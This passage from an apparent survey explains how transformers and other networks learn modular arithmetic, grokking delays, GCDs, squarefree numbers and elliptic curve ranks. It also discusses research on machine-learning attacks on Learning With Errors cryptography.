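The rule fits the paper's experiments but is unproven. The paper also constructs a network that computes such formulas by multiplying out each term separately and then adding the results. A network can therefore express a solution but, as with parity, has difficulty learning one.

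### When some numbers have no inverse

A number has a discrete logarithm only if it has an inverse, meaning a number it can be multiplied by to give 1. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 has an inverse. Modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, only 80 of the 165 numbers have one.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* proposes that the network first sorts numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. With modulus 15, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any two of them modulo 15 gives another number in the group, and multiplying by 6 leaves each of them unchanged, so 6 acts as 1 does in ordinary multiplication. Each number also has a local inverse, which is the member of the group that multiplies with it to give 6. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which has remainder 6 when divided by 15.

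Logarithms also work within the group, because the powers of 3 run through all its members in the order 3, 9, 12, 6. To find 4 × 3, the network can replace 4 with 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves 9. The logarithms of 9 and 3 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, and 3³ = 27 leaves 12. The network can then check the candidate 12 by multiplying the product by 12's local inverse, which gives 6, the group's identity.

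In a one-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 165, the embeddings followed these groups. For the 80 numbers with inverses, 8 of 79 possible frequencies explained 97% of the variation in the embeddings. One attention head's weights depended mainly on which groups *a* and *b* were in, while the weights of the other three also varied within groups.

The predicted waves explained 71% to 99% of the variation in scores, depending on the group. The fit was best for a group with only two members, where there is little to explain, and worst for the numbers with inverses. The paper didn't test what happens when parts of the network are changed, so the evidence is only correlational.

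The account covers only moduli that are not divisible by any perfect square greater than 1. Modulo 4, for example, the number 2 is in a group by itself, but 2 × 2 leaves a remainder of 0, which is outside that group. The group therefore has no member that acts like 1, and no local inverses.

### Sums of many terms

The sum of two numbers below the modulus *q* wraps around at most once, while the sum of *N* random ones wraps around about *N*/2 times on average. Changing any of the numbers changes the answer, so the task becomes hard for much the same reason as parity, which is the case *q* = 2. The hand-built two-layer network in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* needed exponentially more neurons as the number of terms grew.

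In 2025, Eshika Saxena and colleagues made training easier by replacing many of the numbers with zeros, so that the total passed the modulus less often. However, the test inputs contain very few zeros, so they differ from the training inputs. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) leave the inputs unchanged. Instead, for some training examples, they have the network give the sum modulo *Kq* rather than *q*, where *K* is a whole number such as 4.

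Suppose *q* = 7 and the numbers are 5, 6, 4 and 6. Their total is 21, which wraps around 7 three times and leaves 0. Modulo 28, the total doesn't wrap around, so the answer is 21. This also determines the answer modulo 7, because 7 divides 28. The network can therefore use what it learns from the easier problem, modulo 28, on the harder one, modulo 7.

Kikuchi and colleagues compared the two methods on four-layer transformers. The table gives the accuracy with modulus 97 after training on a million examples. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

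| Number of terms | Added zeros | Auxiliary modulus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.9% | 90.1% |
| 16 | 1.1% | 81.9% |
| 32 | 1.0% | 62.2% |

Placing the numbers on a circle before training helped both methods. With this encoding, 128 terms and a modulus of 974,269, the auxiliary method gave an answer within 5% of the modulus for 97% of inputs. The method with added zeros did so for 9.5%, about the same as guessing, and needed ten times as many examples to reach 93.9%. An error of 5% is nearly 49,000 here, so answers within this margin can be far from exact.

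### Noisy sums and cryptography

Approximate answers are still useful for attacking the Learning With Errors problem, the basis of many encryption systems designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker tries to recover a secret list of numbers from many random lists, each paired with a result. The result comes from multiplying each number in the random list by the corresponding secret number, adding the products modulo *q*, and adding a small random error. With *q* = 97, secret (1, 0, 1) and random list (40, 12, 70), the products add up to 110, which is 13 modulo 97, and an error of 1 makes the result 14. Without the errors, the attacker could soon find the secret with ordinary algebra.

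One attack trains a transformer to predict the result from the list. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) explains that once the model predicts better than chance, an attacker can recover the secret by comparing its predictions for related lists. For example, if changing one number never affects the prediction, the secret probably has a 0 in that position.

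The attack is limited by how well the model learns sums that wrap around, so attackers first transform the data to make most of the numbers smaller. Earlier attacks failed if more than three nonzero entries of the secret were in the positions where the numbers stayed large. The 2026 attack handled up to eight with more data and repeated examples.

A successful attack doesn't show that a transformer has learned modular arithmetic. In *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?*, Saxena and Lauter found that the secret could be recovered from models whose predictions were almost never exactly right. The secret was present in the position embeddings, the lists of values that mark each place in the input, which makes sense because the secret determines which positions matter. *NoMod* (2025) uses no transformer. It fits a straight-line formula to the data and treats the sums that wrap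 around as outliers, so the fitted coefficients give the secret directly.

### Rules inferred from examples

In all these tasks, the rule is fixed during training. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) instead trained six-layer transformers to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. Every rule has the form *z* = *ax* + *by* modulo *p*, and the prompt gives values of *x*, *y* and *z* but never *a* or *b*.

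Two examples can be enough to find the rule. Modulo 7, suppose *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 give 1, while *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 give 6. Subtracting the first result from the second gives *b* = 5, so *a* = 3.

The networks trained on 128 rules or fewer didn't reliably handle new rules. Those trained on 256 or 512 did, as long as the values of *x* and *y* were familiar. They could handle new rules combined with new values only when trained on the largest numbers of rules, and only in some training setups.

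Accuracy kept improving as the prompt grew to 32 examples, and fell gradually as Qchohi and Rossi replaced more of the example answers with random numbers. This suggests that the networks combine evidence from many examples instead of solving two equations exactly. The experiments measured only behaviour and uncertainty, so they don't show whether the networks use waves.

### Images instead of symbols

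Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, can learn modular addition too. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) represented the numbers 0 to 22 by pictures of the letters A to W. Given the pictures for *a* and *b*, a one-layer diffusion transformer had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. It learned to do this for pairs not in the training data.

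When each number always had the same picture, the attention layer used four main frequencies. By the input to the feed-forward layer, the separate waves in *a* and *b* had mostly disappeared, and products such as cos *θa* sin *θb* dominated. These products combined according to the trigonometric identities for adding angles. This method is much closer to Clock than to Pizza, so the claim that Clock does not arise in practice doesn't seem to hold for this kind of model.

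With 256 different pictures for each number, the model did the arithmetic in the early steps and improved the drawing in the later ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by inserting a picture of a wrong answer, with noise added, at different steps. The model could still replace it with the right letter early on, but not later. The change came close to the step where the model's internal values stopped being concentrated in a few frequencies.

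## Why can correct answers on new inputs come long after memorisation?

Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but it got most other sums wrong for thousands more steps. Then its accuracy on these held-out sums rose to nearly 100%, an example of grokking. The delay is puzzling because a network that has learned every training answer has very little error left to learn from.

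### The original experiment

Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, and on combining reorderings of five objects.

In their best-known run, the network trained on 4,656 of the 9,312 division equations. It got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out equations stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to approach 100%. Its loss on the held-out equations also rose until about step 100,000, which means it was becoming more confident in wrong answers.

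That run is an extreme case, in which Power and colleagues turned off weight decay and allowed ten times the usual number of steps to show how late generalisation can begin. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the model could generalise. With more data, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose at almost the same time.

The delay is very sensitive to the amount of data. For reorderings, with 25% to 30% of the equations in the training set, removing one percentage point of the equations lengthened the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to learn the training equations hardly changed. (The measured delay also depends on the accuracy that counts as success, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that moving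 the threshold from 95% to 99% can change it.)

Weight decay also made a large difference. With it, each training step changes a weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − *ηλ*) × old weight − *η* × correction,

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *λ* is the strength of the decay. With *η* = 0.001 and *λ* = 1, the usual values in these experiments, a weight loses 0.1% per step. If the training examples do nothing to maintain it, it halves in about 700 steps.

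Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes Power and colleagues tried. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero worked nearly as well, so a preference for small weights can't fully explain the benefit.

### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used to add by rotation, so they could look for the general solution before it affected accuracy. They calculated two extra losses for versions of the network saved during training. For the restricted loss, they kept only those five frequencies in the scores, to measure how well the general solution works alone. For the excluded loss, they removed them and tested on the training pairs, to measure how well the network can do by memorisation.

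These losses divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in this experiment is a single step.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

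During circuit formation, the network keeps answering the training pairs correctly but increasingly computes the answers by rotation. Its weights also shrink, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers. Held-out accuracy probably jumps only then because the memorised part gives arbitrary scores to unseen pairs, and until it fades, these scores outweigh those from the general solution.

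The sudden jump in accuracy therefore follows a long period of gradual change. However, researchers can calculate both losses only after training, because they need the final frequencies. The losses also don't predict when the jump will come.

Judged by the embeddings alone, the general solution would seem to develop later. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) found that structure appeared in a transformer's embeddings at the same time as generalisation. In Nanda and colleagues' network, too, the embeddings became concentrated in a few frequencies mainly during cleanup, but the restricted loss had started to fall much earlier.

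### Is the structure learned late or used late?

A network might learn the right internal structure early and then take a long time to use it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez argued for this explanation in the first version of *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, from April 2026, which studied a transformer trained to compute a single Collatz step. Its encoder processed the input digits, and its decoder wrote the output digits.

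In base 8, a simple classifier could use the encoder's values to tell odd inputs from even ones with 99.7% accuracy by step 2,000, when only 38% of the model's own answers were correct. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also attached a new decoder to a fully trained encoder and kept the encoder fixed. This model reached 70% accuracy at step 24,000, while a model trained from scratch took until step 66,000. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concluded that the decoder caused most of the delay.

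Neither result supports that conclusion. A classifier can read evenness just as well from an untrained base-8 encoder. The transplanted encoder came from a fully trained model, so it already contained everything it had learned during the delay.

A revised version of the paper drops the claim and adds a better test. Gomezjurado Gonzalez saved the encoder at several points in training, froze each copy, and trained a new decoder on it for 1,000 steps.

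| Encoder saved at step | Accuracy with a new decoder |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30.3% |
| 10,000 | 32.8% |
| 50,000 | 59.6% |
| 100,000 | 82.1% |
| 200,000 | 92.9% |
| 500,000 | 93.5% |

New decoders did better with later copies of the encoder than with the copy from step 2,000, which suggests that the encoder was not ready by then. It kept becoming more useful even after the original model had generalised at around step 44,000. The first digit of the answer, which depends on several input digits, also became easier to read from the encoder as training went on. A large part of the delay therefore seems to come from forming features that combine digits. However, the test comes from a single training run, and 1,000 steps may be too few for a decoder to use everything an early encoder contains.

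The trained encoder helped only when data were scarce. With 1,000 training integers, new decoders reached 96% accuracy when attached to a fully trained encoder and 27% when attached to a random one. With 50,000 integers, a decoder attached to a random encoder reached 99% within 2,750 steps, sooner than one attached to the trained encoder. A whole model trained from scratch needed only 1,500 steps.

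### Competing explanations

In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorised answers and a general circuit. Both can raise the score of the right answer, but weight decay penalises large weights. Memorising needs larger weights with every additional training example, while the general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The delay occurs because the general circuit takes longer to form.

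The theory predicts that a network that has generalised should lose its ability to answer new questions if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, because memorising then becomes more efficient again. Varma and colleagues observed this loss. Near the critical number, they also found networks that generalised late and only partly. The loss is strong evidence for the theory, because it would not be explained if the general solution were merely slow to find.

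*Omnigrok*, by Ziming Liu and colleagues, attributes the delay to large initial weights. A network can fit its training data with weights of many sizes but generalises well only within a certain range. If the weights start above that range, the network memorises first and generalises only once weight decay has shrunk them enough. If so, larger initial weights should cause grokking on tasks where it doesn't normally occur, and keeping the weights small should remove the delay in modular arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found evidence for both, including grokking on images of handwritten digits.

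Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation for the delay that doesn't require weight decay. In what researchers call lazy learning, the network first fits the training data by combining its initial random features, which barely change. It only later learns features that suit the task. The length of the delay should then depend on how useful the initial features are and on a scaling factor for the network's output, which controls how soon the features change. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial without weight decay.

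In 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues studied why networks without weight decay often fail to generalise at all. These networks use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can keep reducing its loss just by making all its scores larger. When the right answer's score leads the others by about 17, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The loss on that example is then zero, so the network stops learning from it. If rounding is the cause, a function without this problem should allow grokking without weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues found that it did.

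These explanations are largely compatible. Varma's theory explains why the general solution eventually replaces memorisation, *Omnigrok* and the theory of lazy learning explain why memorisation comes first, and the rounding problem explains why some networks stop improving.

Grokking doesn't strictly require regularisation, meaning weight decay or another method that discourages overfitting. Power and colleagues' division run generalised without weight decay, which contradicts an earlier argument reported in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) that regularisation is necessary. The same argument held that grokking should not happen with unlimited data, and this fits the experiments well. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without regularisation, perhaps because training was too short or because of rounding. The explanation in *Omnigrok* is also incomplete, since pulling weights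 back towards their starting values helped almost as much as shrinking them.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that weight decay only spaces the numbers' embeddings evenly and that the training pairs determine whether this leads to right answers. In their analysis, a network gets a held-out pair right by imitating nearby training pairs, so a badly spread training set limits the accuracy it can reach. They measure progress by the average distance between the embeddings of *i* and *i* + 1, which changes in step with the held-out loss.

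The training set surely matters, but this idea of closeness is doubtful. Multiplying every number by 8 leaves addition modulo 113 unchanged, because 8*a* + 8*b* = 8*c* whenever *a* + *b* = *c*, but it gives each number different neighbours. If a network receives numbers as unrelated symbols, nothing in its input makes 6 closer to 5 than 13 is. The average distance would also fall if weight decay shrank all the embeddings.

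### Predicting the length of the delay

If weight decay controls the delay, its length should be predictable from how fast the weights shrink. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay is proportional to

(1/*γ*) ln(*V*₁/*V*₂).

Here *V*₁ is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised the training data, *V*₂ is the sum after it has generalised, and *γ* is the rate at which the sum shrinks per step. For a given *V*₁ and *V*₂, doubling the learning rate or the weight decay should halve the delay.

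They tested this on one-layer transformers that added modulo 97, with ten runs for each strength of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average step at 99% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1, stronger decay led to faster generalisation, roughly as the law predicts. Above that range, the decay makes it hard for the network to build the large weights it needs for memorising. The failures at 0.01 and below are less informative. Truong and colleagues describe them as a separate regime without grokking, but they stopped these runs after 15,000 steps, and the law implies that generalisation would take over 100,000.

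Truong and colleagues also tried to predict the delay from the first 100 steps after memorisation. Over 60 runs with the same settings, the predictions were off by 35% on average, and 57 were too long. The delay typically varied by about 19% under those settings, so guessing the average delay of a few earlier runs would have been more accurate.

The same team's later paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, gives a more successful formula:

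delay ≈ ln(*V*₁/*V*\*) / (2*κηλ*).

Here *V*\* is the sum of squared weights at which held-out accuracy jumps, and *κ* corrects for the weights shrinking at a different rate than they would under weight decay alone. The team measured *V*\* = 2,501 and *κ* = 0.252 at one combination of settings. If *V*₁ is 12,000, the learning rate is 0.001 and the weight decay is 1, the predicted delay is about 3,100 steps.

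With these two constants held fixed, the formula predicted the delay in 26 runs at other learning rates and weight decays with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. That is about as accurate as it could be, since delays differ by about 20% between runs with identical settings. The formula was less accurate for other moduli, with an average error of 67% for modulus 53.

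The two papers seem to disagree about how fast the weights shrink. The first reports that the sum of squared weights shrinks 41% faster than weight decay alone would imply, and the second that it shrinks about four times more slowly. Part of the disagreement comes from an error in the first paper, which compares its measured rate of 0.14% per step with the 0.1% by which weight decay shrinks each weight. When every weight shrinks by 0.1%, the sum of squares shrinks by 0.2%, so the first paper's weights also shrink more slowly than expected. The remaining difference may come from the curve fitting, because only the first paper allowed the sum to level off above zero.

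*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* also tests whether shrinking weights cause generalisation. At the moment of memorisation, the researchers fixed the sum of squared weights in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of these six runs generalised, while all three unmodified runs did. But reducing every weight by 10% at that moment had no clear effect on the delay.

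Changing all the weights in proportion mostly rescales the scores and leaves the answers the same, so to generalise, the network must also change its weights relative to one another. The paper measures this change as the angle between the current weights and those at memorisation. The angle had reached about 47° when held-out accuracy jumped, but stayed near 12° in the six runs that failed. Such a large change of direction fits better with Varma and colleagues' idea that one solution replaces another than with the idea that the weights only need to get smaller.

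### Rules learned without a delay

Truong and colleagues also trained their transformer on multiplication with four moduli, five runs each, and all 20 runs grokked. With modulus 97, the average delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times the delay for addition. They suggest that multiplication tables have a richer structure and therefore need larger weights to memorise. But multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is equivalent to adding modulo 96, so the longer delay must have another cause, perhaps the products involving zero or some detail of the setup.

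On sparse parity, by contrast, accuracy on training and held-out strings rose together in 15 runs. The network had to find the parity of 3 hidden bits among 20, 30 or 40. With 40 bits, held-out accuracy passed the threshold slightly before training accuracy. The weights grew after the network had fitted its training data, so weight decay had no large-weight solution to remove. Truong and colleagues count this as a successful prediction of their theory.

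The comparison doesn't show that grokking can't occur on parity, because more than the task had changed. The parity runs used a feed-forward network instead of a transformer, and plenty of training data. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* reports three more parity runs, on 3 bits out of 20, in which one-layer transformers also showed no delay, so the type of network is probably not the main reason. The amount of data may be, since William Merrill and colleagues observed grokking on sparse parity in 2023 when they trained a small feed-forward network on a limited set of examples.

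Grokking appears when a network can memorise its training data faster than it can find the general solution. This depends on the amount of data, the initial weights and the optimiser, so the same task can produce grokking in one training run and not in another. With plenty of data, networks can learn the same rules with hardly any delay. The absence of a delay is therefore no evidence that a network has failed to learn a rule. Nor does low held-out accuracy soon after memorisation show that the network will never learn it. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run after 50,000 steps, the network would have seemed only to have memorised its training data.

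## What do transformers learn when asked about common divisors and square factors?

Networks that learn modular addition learn a nearly exact rule. Transformers trained on questions about the factors of whole numbers have mostly learned partial rules that are right in the most common cases, and their accuracy can look impressive even when they have learned very little.

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeatedly replacing the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller one. For 12 and 8, the remainder is 4, which divides 8 exactly, so the GCD is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to compute GCDs, and the models learned a method different from Euclid's.

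### A growing list of divisors

Charton drew pairs of numbers up to a million, wrote them as digits in a base, and trained a separate model for each base. Each model had a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divided both inputs. At first, the list held only numbers whose prime factors all divide the base, because the last few digits of an input determine whether such a number divides it.

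In base 2, the list was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A model can apply it by counting the zeros at the end of each number. For example, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100, which end in three and two zeros. The smaller count is two, so the model outputs 2² = 4, which is correct. But 7 is 111 and 14 is 1110. The first has no zeros at the end, so the model outputs 1, although the GCD is 7. It output 1 for practically every pair with GCD 7.

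Charton measured accuracy on random pairs, and also counted how many of the GCDs from 1 to 100 each model could recognise.

| Base | GCDs recognised | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 997 | 1 | 61.3% |
| 2 | 7 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 13 | 84.7% |
| 30 | 27 | 94.7% |
| 420 | 38 | 96.8% |

Accuracy is high because small GCDs are common. Two random numbers have GCD *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²), which is 60.8% for *k* = 1 and 15.2% for *k* = 2. The base-997 model scored 61.3% by answering 1 almost every time.

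The list also predicts each model's accuracy. For base 10, adding the probabilities of all products of 2s and 5s gives 84.4%, very close to the measured 84.7%. For base 15 it gives 71.2%, and the model scored 71.7%. Charton's formula gives 88.6% and 80.3% for these bases, but it seems to combine the two primes incorrectly, so the list explains the results better than Charton's comparison suggests.

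Larger models didn't learn longer lists of divisors. In base 30, a one-layer model with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and a 714-million-parameter model with 24 layers in both the encoder and decoder scored 93.4%.

The list of GCDs the model recognised grew in sudden steps. The base-30 model soon recognised 17 GCDs. It then learned 25, which also let it recognise 50, 75 and 100 because it had already learned 2, 3 and 4. Later it learned 8 and its products, and finally 27 and 54.

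With large bases, models eventually learned some primes that don't divide the base. A base-1000 model made no visible progress for about 100 epochs (rounds of 300,000 examples), then its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five more epochs. This resembles grokking, except that, as Charton points out, the model received new examples throughout and so had no training set to memorise.

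In one experiment with more large GCDs in the training data, the base-30 model learned 29 and 31 but not 7. Charton calls this counter-intuitive, but the digit weights offer a likely explanation. In base 30, the weights are all 1 modulo 29 and alternate between 1 and −1 modulo 31. Modulo 7, they are less regular, cycling through 1, 2 and 4.

Charton describes the method as a sieve. Each new prime splits every existing group of input pairs by whether both numbers are divisible by that prime. When a base-2 model learns to recognise multiples of 3, it gains the GCDs 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. The evidence comes from the models' answers, not their weights, so it shows which function they compute but not how. Recurrent networks learned similar lists of GCDs, which suggests that the sieve comes more from the task and the training data than from the transformer's design.

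The models that Charton and Narayanan trained on long Collatz steps made similarly systematic mistakes. In over 90% of their errors, they did the arithmetic correctly but applied the odd rule or the halving rule the wrong number of times, usually the largest number of times they had learned so far.

### How the training examples change the list

When Charton drew training pairs uniformly, about 90% of the numbers were above 100,000, and the best basic model recognised 38 GCDs. Charton then made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, so both numbers were below 100 in 11% of the pairs. The best model then recognised 73 GCDs, and the base-10 model improved from 13 to 48. Charton suggests that models memorise the small cases and that this helps them with the large ones, much as children learn multiplication tables.

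Large GCDs were still rare, so Charton also made each GCD *k* appear with probability proportional to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*². This raised the best result to 91 of the GCDs up to 100, and those models missed only the nine primes from 59 to 97. The test pairs were always drawn uniformly, so the models did better when their training data differed from the test data.

The next step was to make all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in the training data. Accuracy on random pairs then fluctuated sharply. A base-10 model scored 81%, 6% and 4% in three successive tests.

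The model still sorted pairs into the same groups, but no answer within a group was now more likely to be correct than the others. A base-10 model that has learned to detect only factors of 2 and 5 can't distinguish the GCDs 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on. With natural frequencies, 1 accounts for about 84% of the pairs in this group, so it is the best answer. The group contains 40 GCDs up to 100, so with equal frequencies each accounts for 2.5% of the pairs. Over five successive epochs, the model's answer for the whole group was 1, then 19, 73, 7 and 13. Small chance differences in the latest examples probably determined the answer each time.

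In base 1000, the model didn't even give the same answer to every pair with the same GCD. After 400 epochs, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with GCD 1. It kept learning, though, and by epoch 740 Charton counted 95 GCDs as correct. With other large bases, the count reached 99. Equal frequencies therefore made the models harder to explain but didn't stop them from learning in these bases.

The count of 95 overstates the model's accuracy, however, because the model was right on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3. Even if it made no other mistakes, it would be right on about 60% of random pairs, slightly fewer than a model that always answers 1 would get right.

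### Squarefree numbers

A number is squarefree if no square greater than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. About 60.79% of whole numbers are squarefree, so a model that always answers "squarefree" is right that often. Two random numbers have GCD 1 with the same probability, because the chance that a prime *p* divides both of them is 1/*p*², which is also the chance that *p*² divides a single random number.

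The Möbius function, *μ*(*n*), is 0 if *n* is not squarefree. Otherwise it is 1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So *μ*(12) = 0, *μ*(6) = 1 and *μ*(30) = −1. No known method of computing it is much faster than factoring *n*.

A network that can spot multiples of 4, 9 and 25 can already identify squarefree numbers with about 97% accuracy. Lowry-Duda wanted to know whether a transformer could learn anything beyond this, so the inputs were residues modulo the first 100 primes, without the residues modulo 4 or any other square.

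The transformers trained on 1.8 million numbers up to 10¹³. After only 200,000 examples they reached 70.64% accuracy, and further training didn't help.

The models might have reconstructed *n* from its residues. The failures to recover a number's size or its residue modulo 4 from the same list are evidence against this, and other transformers failed completely when asked to produce *n* from its first ten residues. Lowry-Duda also replaced the list with residues modulo the next hundred primes, from 547 to 1223. These determine *n* just as well, but the models then identified squarefree numbers no better than chance.

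So the small primes had to matter. A model given only the residues modulo 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, almost as high as with all 100 residues.

### Why evenness is enough for 70%

Doubling an odd squarefree number gives an even squarefree number, and every even squarefree number arises this way. There are therefore as many even ones up to a given limit as odd ones up to half that limit, which makes even ones half as common as odd ones. This means two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd.

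Since half of all numbers are even, the probabilities are

- P(squarefree, if even) = (⅓ × 0.6079) / ½ ≈ 0.405
- P(squarefree, if odd) = (⅔ × 0.6079) / ½ ≈ 0.811.

The best guess is therefore "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. It is right for 81.1% of odd numbers and 59.5% of even ones, or about 70.3% overall.

The residue modulo 3 changes these probabilities but never changes the best guess.

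| Probability of being squarefree | Not divisible by 3 | Divisible by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Even | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Divisibility by primes larger than 2 rarely changes the best guess about whether a number is squarefree. One exception is an odd number divisible by 3, 5 and 7, which is squarefree with probability only 0.44. Lowry-Duda calculated that knowing divisibility by the first 25 primes gives an accuracy of at most 70.34%, barely more than knowing only whether the number is even. The measured accuracy for the full list, 70.64%, is consistent with these calculations, because a test on 20,000 numbers has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points.

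*Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory* (Lowry-Duda, 2026) describes another check, in which shuffling the residues in the input had practically no effect on a trained model's accuracy as long as the residues modulo 2, 3 and 5 stayed in place.

The model didn't rely on evenness alone, though. According to Lowry-Duda's counts, it labeled 12,655 of the 20,000 numbers squarefree, or 63%, whereas a model using only evenness would do so for about half. It must therefore have labeled many even numbers squarefree. This could have had almost no effect on its accuracy. An even number with no small odd prime factors is squarefree almost exactly when 4 doesn't divide it, which is true half the time, so either answer is about equally accurate. The model may well have used the other residues to pick out such numbers, which a test that measures only accuracy, like the shuffling,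 would not detect.

### The sign of the Möbius function

Transformers trained to give *μ*(*n*) itself reached 50.98% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. Evenness explains this too, since answering 0 for even numbers (right 59.5% of the time) and 1 for odd numbers (right 40.5% of the time) gives 50% accuracy overall. When Lowry-Duda trained models only on squarefree numbers, where *μ*(*n*) is always 1 or −1, they did no better than guessing. The original models had learned something about square factors but nothing about whether the number of prime factors is odd or even.

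Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proves that simpler networks should fail in the same way. The theorem covers feed-forward networks that start from random weights, receive the residues modulo *d* primes as points on circles, and train by gradient descent with added noise. If the number of steps and the precision of the gradient grow no faster than some power of *d*, the trained network almost certainly predicts *μ* at most negligibly better than always answering 0.

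The proof uses Harold Davenport's 1937 theorem that *μ* has almost no correlation with any wave in *n*. Such waves let a network add modulo 113, but they are useless here. The argument resembles Kim and Suzuki's for parity, but uses shifted versions of *μ* instead of the parities of different subsets.

The theorem applies only when *d* is large enough, and it doesn't cover transformers with learned embeddings and standard training. Pozdnyakov conjectures that those fail as well. Lowry-Duda has challenged researchers to train a model that distinguishes *μ* = 1 from *μ* = −1 more than 51% of the time, using only inputs that are quick to compute.

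### Predicting and computing

Lowry-Duda concludes that the models were predicting *μ* rather than computing it. Unlike a method for computing *μ*, which has to be right for every number, a predictive model only has to be right often, and training reinforces any correlation that helps. Lowry-Duda found that mathematicians who heard about the results tended to look for an algorithm that computes *μ* from residues, which led them away from the simple statistical explanation.

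Charton's models sorted pairs almost perfectly by the divisors they had learned, which is a real computation, but their answer for each group was the most common GCD in that group. The answers therefore became unstable when every GCD was equally common, even though the groups stayed the same.

A successful prediction shows that the inputs contain useful information, even if the model can't explain it. Lowry-Duda learned from the models how much evenness reveals about whether a number is squarefree. A failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since the transformers couldn't reliably find the residue modulo 4 even though the inputs determine it.

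### A more interesting prediction

A result from June 2026 shows that a small transformer can also learn a correlation that number theorists take seriously. The task concerns elliptic curves, given by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1. A curve's rank, which can be very hard to determine, measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many solutions in fractions.

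It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime. Modulo 5, the equation above has eight. For most primes, the trace *a*ₚ is *p* minus this count, so here *a*₅ = 5 − 8 = −3. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo primes and therefore lower traces. The Mestre–Nagao sum combines this evidence:

(1/log *B*) × the sum of (log *p*/*p*) *a*ₚ over all primes *p* up to *B*.

Number theorists have used such sums to find curves of high rank. Like the guess from evenness, the sum predicts the rank but doesn't prove it.

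A two-layer transformer had to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1, given each curve's first 128 traces. These were scaled to a standard range and included the traces for composite positions. The model was over 99% accurate on both ranks, for curves with a conductor (a measure of a curve's complexity) of up to 10,000. In one feed-forward layer, 20 of the 512 neurons contained nearly all the information it needed. A simple classifier using only these neurons put a random pair of curves, one of each rank, in the right order 99.2% of the time.

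The input to the most informative neuron was close to a weighted sum of the traces. The fitted weights had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Mestre–Nagao weights, so both put the primes in almost exactly the same order of importance. The neuron's ReLU acted as a threshold, making the neuron active for most rank-0 curves and inactive for most rank-1 curves. Two more of the five most informative neurons matched the Mestre–Nagao formula about as closely. Together, the 20 neurons separated the ranks better than any single Mestre–Nagao sum.

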